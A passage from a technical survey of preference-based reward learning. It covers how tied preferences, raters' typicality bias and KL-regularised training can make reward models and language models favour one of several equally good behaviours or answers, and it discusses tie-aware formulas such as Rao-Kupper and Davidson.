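In some of their tests, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated trainer that always chose the clip with the higher return and called the clips equal when their returns matched. Equal returns were fairly common in Atari games where the player rarely scores. This trainer would call the two routes equal every time, so experiments that rely on it can't show what effect a human preference between them would have.

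### What the trainer is supposed to compare

The formula works with any score for a stretch of behaviour, and researchers disagree about which score people use. Most methods assume that people compare the *summed reward* within each stretch, also called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare *regret*, which is how far a stretch falls short of the best the agent could have done.

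An agent on a board loses a point for every step it takes until it reaches the goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the first account predicts that people would choose each equally often, but most people would prefer the clip in which the agent moves towards the goal.

Regret captures this by including where the stretch starts and ends. If moves never fail, the regret of a stretch $\sigma$ of $n$ steps is

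$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t+V^*(s_n)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return available from situation $s$. The two steps towards the goal have no regret. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the regret with its sign reversed takes the place of the return, so the predicted share for the better clip is 98%.

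When moves can fail, the researchers define regret by the quality of the decisions and ignore luck. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas under the summed-reward account the winning clip scores very high.

The researchers tested both accounts on the 1,812 answers from their delivery van experiment, in which each participant had judged 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. Because they had written the van's rewards themselves, they could calculate both scores for every drive. They fitted only the overall scale of the rewards on nine-tenths of the answers, measured the average loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every answer had been used for testing.

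| Account of what people compare | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (every answer is a coin toss) | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither account predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 means, roughly, that the formula typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Among pairs in which the summed rewards always differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the drive that left the van better placed than it had been at the start, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Summed reward cannot explain this preference.

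The choice of account also affected what the van learned. When the researchers divided the answers into small sets of about 18 to 90, rewards fitted with regret led to nearly perfect driving more often than rewards fitted with summed reward. With larger sets, both always led to nearly perfect driving, but summed reward did so only with the help of a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected just to improve it. Without that batch, the van drove worse than one moving at random.

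### Why neither account predicts a preference

Both accounts predict an even split between the two routes. Each route earns 10, so the summed rewards are equal, and each consists entirely of optimal moves, so both have zero regret. The two accounts become the same formula whenever two stretches start in the same place, finish the task and contain no random moves. They also give the same prediction if the trainer sees only the first step of each route, because that step has zero reward and zero regret.

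Mistakes can't explain a consistent preference for the safe route either. Trainers who sometimes press the wrong key do so in both directions, which moves the split towards 50%. If trainers keep choosing the safe route, they must differ in some way from the trainers the formula describes. They may have a different reward in mind, in which walking beside a pit is bad in itself. They may believe that the agent could fall, as trainers did in the experiments with the elf and the self-driving car. Or they may judge by another standard, such as what a machine ought to learn or which path looks tidier. Dandekar and colleagues' model allows for trainers who believe the agent could fall, by replacing the best possible policy with the one the trainer expects.

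The standard accounts don't represent trainers' beliefs or habits, so a program that uses one can reproduce the trainers' choices only by giving the safe route a higher reward.

Assuming the wrong account of how people choose does not by itself make the learned reward favour one of the tied behaviours. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes that they choose by summed reward. The program then learns approximately how far each action falls short of the best one available, with zero for the best actions and a negative number for all others. If it learned these numbers exactly, an agent that used them as rewards would have the same optimal policies as before, and the two routes would still tie. But small errors can do damage, for example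 by giving a walk in a circle a positive total, so that the agent gains by repeating it for ever.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose that 60% of trainers always pick the safe route and the other 40% pick at random. This split is an assumption based on the proportions among the ten students in Sahni's study.

The safe route then wins 60% of the comparisons and half of the remaining 40%, for a total of 80%. The fitted gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. It would be the same if the indifferent trainers had answered "equal", because each such answer counts as half a vote for each route. It would also be the same if every trainer chose the safe route four times out of five.

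Christiano and colleagues made an adjustment that would enlarge this gap. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even an obvious comparison sometimes gets a careless answer. Some of the votes for the risky route would then be random, so attentive trainers would choose the safe route an estimated 83% of the time, and the gap would rise to $\ln 5$, or 1.61.

To see how large a gap of 1.39 is, suppose that trainers also prefer a successful walk past the pits to one that ends in the first pit 99% of the time, which gives a gap of 4.60. The reward model therefore treats choosing the risky route as about three-tenths as bad as falling in. Under the stated reward, falling in loses 20 points and choosing the risky route loses none. An agent trained on the fitted numbers would avoid the risky route about as strongly as if it had a 30% chance of falling in, even if every trainer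 who preferred the safe route had a 1% chance in mind.

### How training enlarges the gap

An agent that maximises the learned reward will always take the safe route, however small the gap in reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that split human judges 51 to 49. A reward model that reflects this split perfectly assigns the first answer a slightly higher reward, and a language model that maximises the reward produces only that answer. The paper calls this loss of the minority's choice *preference collapse*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same result as high reward with low diversity.

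In the two-route example, nobody loses out this way, because the 40% who chose at random had no opposing preference. But the data would look the same if 20% of trainers had firmly wanted the agent to learn the risky route.

Even a perfectly even split would not guarantee an agent that uses both routes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised agent that chooses between whole outcomes and gradually shifts its probabilities towards higher reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is how far its reward exceeds the agent's current average, then

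$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_ia_i-p_ja_j.$$

Suppose that the agent takes the safe route successfully 50% of the time, takes the risky one successfully 30% of the time and falls into a pit 20% of the time. With the stated rewards of +10 and −10, its average reward is 6, and both successful outcomes exceed this by 4. The right-hand side is $0.5\times4-0.3\times4=0.8$. The agent's preference for the route it already takes more often therefore grows, although that route is no better. This effect weakens as falls become rare, since the average then approaches 10. If the two routes started out equally likely, they would stay so, but any small imbalance would grow.

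Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid with four equally good regions, where a standard training algorithm ended up almost entirely in one region despite a bonus for acting randomly. When the options are equally rewarded, the one the algorithm settles on is a matter of chance. But if the learned reward already favours the safe route because the trainers preferred it, the algorithm will usually settle on that route.

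Developers often restrain training with a penalty for moving away from the *starting policy*, the one that the agent had before this stage of training. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty (most papers write it as $\beta$). The term $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over what the trained agent does. It is zero if the policy has not changed.

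*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy under this penalty. At the optimum, no small shift in probability between options can help, so for every option $y$

$$R(y)-b\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

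$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}.$$

For two routes, the agent's final odds are its starting odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/b}$. Since the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, this factor is the trainers' odds raised to the power $1/b$. In the example, the trainers' odds were 4 to 1. If the agent starts out taking both routes equally often, its final odds are also 4 to 1 with $b=1$, but $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one, with $b=0.1$.

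The table gives the share of attempts in which such an agent ends up taking the safe route.

| Trainers' choices for the safe route | $b=1$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.1$ | $b=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A penalty of $b=0.1$ therefore preserves some variety when trainers are almost evenly split, but practically none once 60% of their choices favour one behaviour. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mention values of $b$ as low as 0.001. They argue that an agent that optimises this objective correctly will lose variety, so the loss is not a failure of training. The effect of $b$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a fixed spread before training,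 which changes every gap between rewards and so has the same effect as changing $b$.

The starting policy also matters. If two options have the same reward, training leaves their odds unchanged, whatever the value of $b$. An agent that initially takes the risky route 99 times out of 100 would continue to do so. With the reward gap of 1.39 and $b=1$, the same agent would take the safe route only about 4% of the time, although its trainers chose that route in 80% of comparisons. With $b=0.1$, the odds would be over 10,000 to 1 in favour of the safe route.

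### What the program may wrongly infer

So far the reward model has only scored two routes. Designers usually want it to score behaviour that no trainer has judged, which requires attributing the difference between the two routes' scores to some feature of the routes. Comparing two complete routes shows that their total rewards differ, but not which squares or features produced the difference.

If the pits are always on the right-hand side of the board, the trainers' choices fit a reward for keeping left as well as they fit a reward for keeping away from pits. New comparisons on the same board would not reveal which reward the program has learned. On a mirrored board, where the pits are on the left, an agent that had learned to keep left would walk towards them.

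Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this kind of mistake in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in the usual direction, when it should have rewarded a small distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot pushed the spoon towards the back of the person's head and beyond.

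The reward model learned from over 52,000 comparisons and predicted 97.6% of new ones correctly. Yet the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, so human bias played no part. Human trainers who favour one route could add another misleading pattern.

The program could also learn a reward that favours long routes. If the safe route in the data takes ten moves and the risky one eight, a bonus of 0.69 for each extra move would fit an 80% share for the safe route. An agent trained on that bonus would do best by never reaching the goal. In the two-route world both routes are equally long, so the trainers' choice between them neither suggests such a bonus nor rules one out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that, under the summed-reward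 account, adding the same number to every step's reward changes no prediction about stretches of equal length. A reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step may therefore fit the same answers, although an agent with the second reward would avoid the goal. This problem made the summed-reward method do extremely badly in the paper's experiments until the researchers added a workaround. Regret avoids the problem because adding a constant can change which moves count as mistakes.

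A learned reward may also reflect what a person believes rather than what they want. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid as quickly as possible. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. If a program uses the real layout and is built to assume that the person knows it too, it can fit this choice only by assigning a large reward to the left, where the person wanted nothing.

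Similarly, if trainers keep away from the pits because they wrongly think the ground is slippery, such a program will infer that they dislike the squares beside the pits.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest fitting two functions, one for the reward and one for how well the person expects things to go after a clip ends. A clip's score is its summed reward plus this expectation, $\sum_t r_t+V(s_n)$. $V$ may be wrong, unlike the $V^*$ in the formula for regret. They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted the same thing, one of whom believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the other side. The program recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy.

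This method would help with clips that stop beside a pit, where a worried trainer has low expectations of what comes next. It would not help with two complete walks, because both end at the goal. The expectations then cancel out, and the program again has to attribute the trainer's choice to the reward. The method separates out only beliefs about what happens after a clip, so it misses a trainer's belief that the agent was lucky not to slip during it.

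### When the learned preference matters

On the original board, none of these mistakes harms the agent's performance, and if the agent can fall, the bias towards the safe route helps it.

Problems start when designers reuse the reward model where the routes are not equally good. Suppose that the program has correctly attributed the trainers' choices to the pits and has divided the gap of 1.39 evenly among the five squares beside them. Each such square then lowers the reward by about 0.28. On a new board where the only route to the goal crosses 22 of these squares, the extra 17 lower the reward by about 4.7. Trainers preferred a successful walk past five pits to a fall into the first one by only 4.60, so an agent that maximises this reward would step into the first pit to avoid walking past the others, although no trainer can have wanted that.

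On a less extreme board, the agent would only take detours. Whether these are unnecessary depends on how dangerous the shorter route is, and the learned penalty is a poor guide to the danger because it reflects how often trainers agreed. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of falling at each step could receive the same penalty as an agent with a one in ten chance, if trainers chose the safe route 80% of the time in both cases. The penalty also stays the same if developers later make the agent less likely to fall.

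## Equally good answers from language models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, gives the example of the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A language model that answers "red" does as well as one that answers "indigo", just as the agent on the two-route board earns 10 by either route. The prompt corresponds to the starting corner, and each possible answer corresponds to a route. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each answer. Its trainers, whom researchers usually call raters, score or compare written answers.

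Raters may prefer some correct answers to a question about rainbows over others, even though the question involves no danger, such as a pit, for them to steer the model away from.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They draw on older findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

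To test this on answers of equal quality, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. To measure familiarity, they used a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not been trained to answer people. They treated an answer as more familiar if the base model gave it a higher probability, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to see whether familiarity predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

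More familiar answers tended to get higher ratings. The weight on familiarity, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more familiar than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating, compared with 50% when the two were equally familiar.

However, one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or more complete, and a clear answer may also be easier for a base model to predict. Part of the effect could therefore be a preference for better writing. The analysis also considered only which answer had the higher helpfulness rating, so it shows which kind of answer people prefer when they see a difference, but not how often they see none.

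When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the weight was slightly lower, between 0.46 and 0.49. They also checked four more datasets with five base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate rating for correctness, and better answers may simply be more probable. In one of these datasets, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

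### How a small preference could narrow a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues treat the preference for familiar text as part of the reward. Let $R_{\text{true}}(y)$ be how good an answer $y$ is, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving it. Leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward that raters' judgements imply is

$$R(y)=R_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y).$$

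If developers train the model on this reward with the usual penalty of strength $b$ for moving away from the base model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/b}\,e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/b}.$$

Equally good answers have the same last factor, so they differ only in the power of $\pi_0$. The exponent is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, which shifts probability from the rarer of these answers to the more common ones.

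Suppose that a base model names blue 40% of the time, red 30%, green 15%, orange and yellow 5% each, violet 4% and indigo 1%. With $\alpha=0.57$, the formula gives these shares after training:

| Answer | Before training | After, with $b=1$ | After, with $b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 40% | 51% | 87% |
| Red | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| Green | 15% | 11% | 0.1% |
| The other four together | 15% | 5% | under 0.001% |

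If raters had no preference for familiar text, the exponent would be 1 and the shares would stay as they were before training.

The raters in this example choose blue because they prefer what people usually write. The base model learned from what people usually write, so this preference always reinforces the model's own. On the two-route board, by contrast, trainers who favour the safe route may have to overcome an agent's initial preference for the other.

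The measured value of $\alpha$ cannot be applied directly to long answers, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to an average over tokens, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer such as "blue", but for answers of a hundred tokens, differences in the total are about a hundred times as large as differences in the average, so an exponent based on 0.57 would greatly exaggerate the effect. Starting from the odds is safer. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival had odds of at least 1.42 to 1 of getting the higher rating. With $b=0.1$, training on that preference would multiply the model's own odds in favour of the familiar answer by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33.

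### How raters and reward models judge similar answers

In RLHF, raters' preferences usually reach the language model through a reward model, which may add biases of its own. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how well reward models match people when several answers are good. They used 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of ten pairs. This produced 31,250 judgements, with far more per answer than the three or so usual in such datasets.

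People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs their ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. No one judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show whether people had settled tastes or were choosing almost at random.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human rating of each answer with scores from six leading reward models, probabilities from 56 language models, and ratings from four language models acting as judges. The models' scores matched the human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. The researchers conclude that reward models fail to give similar scores to different answers that are equally good.

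The result for answers of similar quality is weaker evidence than it seems, because narrowing the range of quality by itself lowers the correlation. If all the answers in a group were equally good, any differences between their average ratings would be due to chance, and even a perfect reward model could not predict them. Correlation also does not depend on the scale of the scores. A reward model that scores similar answers a hundredth of a point apart can have the same correlation with human ratings as one that scores them five points apart, although the second would have a much larger effect in training.

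### A direct test of ties

*RewardBench 2* tests the size of these gaps. For its Ties part, the researchers wrote 102 prompts like the one about the rainbow, with some help from AI models. The score depends on whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

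Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "indigo" 4.2 and "brown" 3.0, and scores the other colours of the rainbow between red and indigo. The correct answers differ by at most 0.8, and the lowest of them is 1.2 above brown, so the model does well on both components. If indigo received only 3.5, the model would still rank every correct answer above brown, but red and indigo would differ by 1.5, three times the difference between indigo and the wrong answer, brown.

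Malik and colleagues list results for 21 leading models, whose Ties scores range from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. Some are purpose-built reward models, and others are general language models prompted to act as judges. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Average over all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Malik and colleagues' reward model, 70B | 76.1 | 88.3 |
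| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Malik and colleagues' reward model, 8B | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average score was not among the best on ties. Size may help, since the researchers' own reward model did much better on ties with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

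These scores are from 2025, and current models may do better. Two later papers use the benchmark but give no comparable figures. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties part because it does not fit the paper's evaluation method. *VERA* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, includes it but has the judge select answers, which ignores the size of the gaps between them.

A language model can lose its variety even when the reward model used to train it scores well on the benchmark. The reward model in the first example does well, with a gap of only 0.8 between red and indigo. But under a penalty of $b=0.1$, training on those scores would multiply the odds of red over indigo by $e^8$, or about 3,000. The benchmark tests whether the push towards correct answers is stronger than the push towards a favourite among them, but not whether the favourite is also the most familiar answer.

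### How alike models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much language models repeat themselves. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They scored the similarity of two answers with a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

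Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that the river dominates. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, and in 90.2% of a set of answers from Jiang and colleagues' study. But they argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as a reference, and these have very little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, because both answers addressed the same request in a similar style.

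This does not explain all of the similarity, since ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected answers from people, though, and many people might also compare time to a river. The results therefore show that models' answers are alike, but not that training made them alike.

Comparing a model before and after training is more informative. Zhang and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. They had each version continue poems and measured how much its continuations differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on comparisons.

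Training on comparisons therefore halved the remaining variety, as one would expect if raters prefer familiar text. But the model had already lost more than half its variety before this training, so comparisons cannot have caused that loss. The base model's score may include continuations that ignored the instructions, which would make the earlier loss look larger than it was.

Supervised fine-tuning can leave models with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures this by comparing models' variety with that of the text they are meant to match.

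Models can often still give the lost answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked the model trained on comparisons for several continuations with a probability for each, and its variety rose from 10.8% to about 30%. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers covered about as many correct ones, or slightly more. Training seems to have changed the model's default answer more than the range of answers it can give.

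### Narrowing without raters

A model can also lose variety when no rater has expressed a preference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* demonstrates this with a very simple experiment, in which researchers trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random. A program gave the model a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random starting conditions. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had been more likely to output before training.

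The paper attributes such results to the training objective, because the best policy under the penalty keeps the model's starting odds between equally rewarded answers. This explains why training does not restore balance, but it can't fully explain the experiment's results.

Nearly every run stopped producing one of the numbers completely, and some settled on 2, which was less likely at the start. A policy that kept its starting odds would have gone on giving 2 occasionally and never come to prefer it, so the learning process must have changed those odds. This would fit the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which updates favour whichever answer the model already gives more often. A few chance 2s early in training could give that number a lead, and once the model stops producing 1s, it can't earn any more reward for them.

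The loss of variety is not always large. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports another experiment, in which researchers trained a small chatbot on creative questions using a learned reward model. With a standard training algorithm, variety of wording increased (from 0.413 to 0.497 on one measure), while variety of meaning fell a little (from 0.220 to 0.193). Measuring only wording would therefore have suggested that training made the chatbot more varied. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

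Raters' preferences and the training process can thus each narrow a model's answers. They can also combine, when raters' liking for familiar text makes the rewards unequal and training enlarges the difference. How much each contributes is less clear. Zhang and colleagues showed that the preference exists and derived its effect from a formula, but they did not compare a model trained on raters' judgements with one trained on the same judgements with the preference removed. The experiment with 1 and 2 shows that training is sufficient in a toy task, but its rewards came from a program, so the result is little evidence of how much raters add in a real task. Collecting more judgements would neither show how much each contributes nor prevent the narrowing, because a reward model that fits raters perfectly also reproduces their liking for familiar text.

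### How far the comparison with the two routes goes

On the two-route board and in the rainbow example, the judge's preference can settle a tie, and that preference may come partly from doubt. A rater who isn't sure that indigo counts as a colour of the rainbow has a good reason to prefer "red", much like a trainer who thinks the agent might slip. Matching answers on correctness reduces this problem but may not remove it, since a rater can give two answers the same rating while being less sure of one.

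Evidence that raters like familiar answers is not evidence that they like cautious ones. If most written descriptions of the board recommended the route beside the pits, raters who preferred familiar text would favour that route, while raters who preferred safety would favour the other.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested whether raters favour the more cautious of two equally helpful answers. Such a test would have to separate caution from familiarity, because cautious phrases such as "ask your doctor" are often familiar too, and raters who prefer them might be responding to either quality. Researchers could do this by including pairs in which the more cautious answer has the less familiar wording.

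Losing the alternatives also matters more for a language model than for an agent that always starts in the same corner. "Blue" is a good answer for someone who asks once for a colour of the rainbow, but many people ask language models for ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' collection of real open-ended prompts, 58% were requests for creative content and 15% were requests for brainstorming. If a hundred writers ask for a story about a disappearance, each may get a good one, and they may notice that the plots are all the same only when they compare them.

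## Ways to record, explain or correct the preference

Trainers who choose the route away from the pits may fear a slip or may simply like how the path looks, and the choice alone does not show which. Researchers have tried to learn more from such choices by offering trainers more answers, asking for their reasons, teaching them how to judge, and having programs estimate what they believe. None of these researchers appears to have tested these methods on an exact tie between a safe route and a risky one, so the effect on the two-route board can so far only be calculated.

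### Letting trainers answer "equal"

Programs that accept the answer "equal" often count it as half a vote for each option. On its own, this changes very little. In the earlier example, with 60% of trainers always choosing the safe route and 40% indifferent, the reward gap is 1.39 whether the indifferent trainers answer "equal" or toss coins. To use the extra answer, the program needs a formula that predicts ties.

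Rao and Kupper published one in 1967. It adds a number $\theta$, which is at least 1, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+\theta e^{R_2}}.$$

Swapping the two returns gives the probability of preferring the second option, and the remaining probability is that of "equal". *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains ties by saying that a judge can't tell two options apart when their scores differ by less than a threshold. When the returns are the same, the probability of "equal" is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, or two-thirds for $\theta=5$. When $\theta=1$, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

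Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970, which *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) writes as

$$P(1\sim 2)=\frac{e^{\nu+(R_1+R_2)/2}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{\nu+(R_1+R_2)/2}},$$

where a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out the main difference. Among the people who do choose, Davidson's formula keeps the same odds as the Bradley-Terry model, and Rao and Kupper's does not.

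Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a program loses when people with no preference have to choose anyway. They assumed that people follow Rao and Kupper's formula and that those who would have answered "equal" pick at random. If the true gap between two rewards is $\Delta$, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then gives

$$\hat{\Delta}=\Delta+\ln\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

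The second term always pulls the gap towards zero. With $\theta=5$ and a true gap of 1.39, about 44% of people would choose the better option, 5% the worse one, and 51% would call them equal. If that 51% have to guess, the better option gets 70% of the votes and the fitted gap is only 0.84.

For an exact tie, $\Delta$ and the error are both zero. Forcing a choice does not create a preference as long as indifferent people pick at random, but they may not. In one of the map experiments described earlier, people chose the route with the straighter start 64% of the time. If trainers who saw no difference in safety followed the same habit, a program would fit a gap of 0.58 between two routes that nobody thought differed in value. An "equal" button would prevent this only if trainers used it, and people who don't notice their own habit might not.

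Allowing ties also doesn't shrink a preference that trainers do hold. Suppose that 60% choose the safe route, 40% answer "equal" and nobody chooses the risky one. With $\theta$ fixed at 5, fitting Rao and Kupper's formula gives a gap of about 2.06, which is larger than the 1.39 from half-votes. If the program also fits $\theta$, the gap grows without limit, because no trainer preferred the risky route. Allowing ties does give the designers a record that 40% of their trainers had no preference.

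The experimental evidence for tie formulas is limited. Liu and colleagues had no large set of human judgements that included ties, so they used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to find ties in a public set of over 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, so the two models differed on what counts as a tie. The researchers then trained small language models on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The more ties the data contained, the more often training with the tie formula beat the ordinary method, and the advantage was clear when every pair was a tie. That last case favours the tie formula most, because the ordinary method then has only near-arbitrary choices to learn from.

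Other results are less encouraging. *RENEW* (2026), which uses a simulated trainer to improve programs that predict how a world will respond, compared leaving ties out with counting them as half-votes and found only small differences, some favouring each method. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* tested ways of handling ties in contests between learning programs. Davidson's formula did clearly worse than simple rules such as half-votes, which surprised the researchers.

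Designers can also supply ties themselves. To stop a program from mistaking a wish to avoid pits for a wish to keep left, they could add pairs of walks that differ only in which side they use, and label each walk the winner half the time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studied this technique for language models that pick up irrelevant habits from comparisons, such as favouring long answers. If the model currently scores the two halves of a tie $m$ points apart, training on the tie pushes the scores together with a strength proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$. A tie whose halves already score equally therefore has no effect. For this reason, Moya and colleagues selected the ties that their theory predicted would help most. One simple rule was to take those with the largest $|m|$. The selected ties reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as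 a larger number picked at random.

This works only if the designers are right about what is irrelevant. If they labelled the pit route and the safe route as a tie, the reward model would learn not to prefer the safe route, whether or not the ground was slippery.

### Asking for the reason

A trainer might rate two routes "equal" because one seems safer and the other tidier, or because the trainer sees no difference between them. *EditReward* (2025), a paper on judging edited images, notes that an overall tie often hides opposite strengths.

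Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, had trainers add warnings to some of their choices. Their agent crosses a small island to a goal, and stepping into the water kills it. Before some of its moves, it offers the trainer two actions. The trainer picks one or neither, and adds a warning if either is deadly. When a choice carries a warning, the preferred action counts as 1 and the other as 0. When both actions are safe, the preferred one counts as only 0.75 and the other as 0.25.

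In 1,000 simulated runs, agents whose trainers gave only preferences died an average of 0.07 times before finding the best route. The average fell to 0.04 when trainers added warnings, and to 0.02 when a warning also prompted questions about other actions the agent could have taken. Ordinary trial and error took at least 20 deaths, so preferences alone accounted for most of the reduction. Eight people also trained a real mobile robot on a copy of the island, taking about five minutes each.

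The same group, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, later used such labels to fit a reward model in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. A person compared 500 pairs of short clips from a car-racing game. The person first answered whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass, and chose between the clips only if both were safe. This took 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.1 for a plain forced choice. With extra weight given to safety, the trained car never drove on the grass and scored about 2,100 points. Without that weight, it scored about 2,400 but spent 6% of its time on the grass.

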